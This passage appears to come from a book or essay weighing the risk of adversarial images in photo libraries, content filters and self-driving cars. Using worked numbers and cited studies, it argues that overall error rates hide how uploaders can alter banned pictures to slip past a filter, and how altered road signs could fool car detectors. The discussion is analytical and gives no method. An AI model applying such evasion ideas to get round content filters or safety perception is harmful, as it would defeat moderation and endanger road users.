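How much adversarial images matter depends on who supplies the pictures and how much harm a mistake does. The owner of a photo library takes or chooses nearly all of the pictures in it and wants the program to label them correctly. A mistake means a search for "beach" misses a photo. Adversarial images could get in if the owner saved protected pictures from the internet, but they would probably make up well under 2% of the library, the share at which the network in the earlier example lost its lead. The intended-task reply seems right for this job.

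A content filter is close to the opposite case, because the people it is meant to stop choose the pictures. Suppose a filter checks a million pictures, of which 1,000 break the rules, and misclassifies 1% of the banned pictures and 1% of the rest. It misses 10 banned pictures. If uploaders then alter 300 of the banned pictures so that the filter misses all of them, it misses 307, or almost a third, yet its overall error rate rises only from 1.00% to 1.03%. A person who misclassified 3% of the pictures, altered or not, would have an overall error rate nearly three times as high but would miss only 30 banned pictures. Comparing error rates over all uploads would therefore favor the filter, even though the person does this job better.

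As Gilmer and colleagues describe, the filter's operators have an advantage if attackers settle on a fixed trick, because the operators can collect examples and train the filter to catch it. But uploaders can keep trying new versions until one gets through, so the result depends on who adapts faster.

Most scenes that a driving system processes have not been arranged to cause a mistake, but anyone can put a sticker beside a road, and an error can kill someone. A single altered sign would produce thousands of adversarial pictures, at least one for each passing car, and cars that run the same network would tend to make the same mistake. A few attackers could therefore affect a large share of the pictures taken at one junction.

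Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, call adversarial images a huge risk. But misreading one frame does not necessarily cause an accident. Driving systems track objects across frames, and *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports that this makes attacks harder, although carefully built ones still fool the detector. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) examines how such attacks affect the driving system as a whole. Gilmer and colleagues add that designers already have to plan for blown-over signs, signs the detector misses, and pedestrians in T-shirts with road signs printed on them. A detector that resists tiny perturbations but misses more ordinary signs would not obviously make a car safer.

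The argument about the knocked-over sign is convincing as advice on where to focus security work, but it gives less support to the claim that networks see better than people. A missing stop sign can mislead a human driver as well as a self-driving car, so it doesn't show which of them sees better. But people still recognise a stop sign when a pattern on it fools the car's detector.
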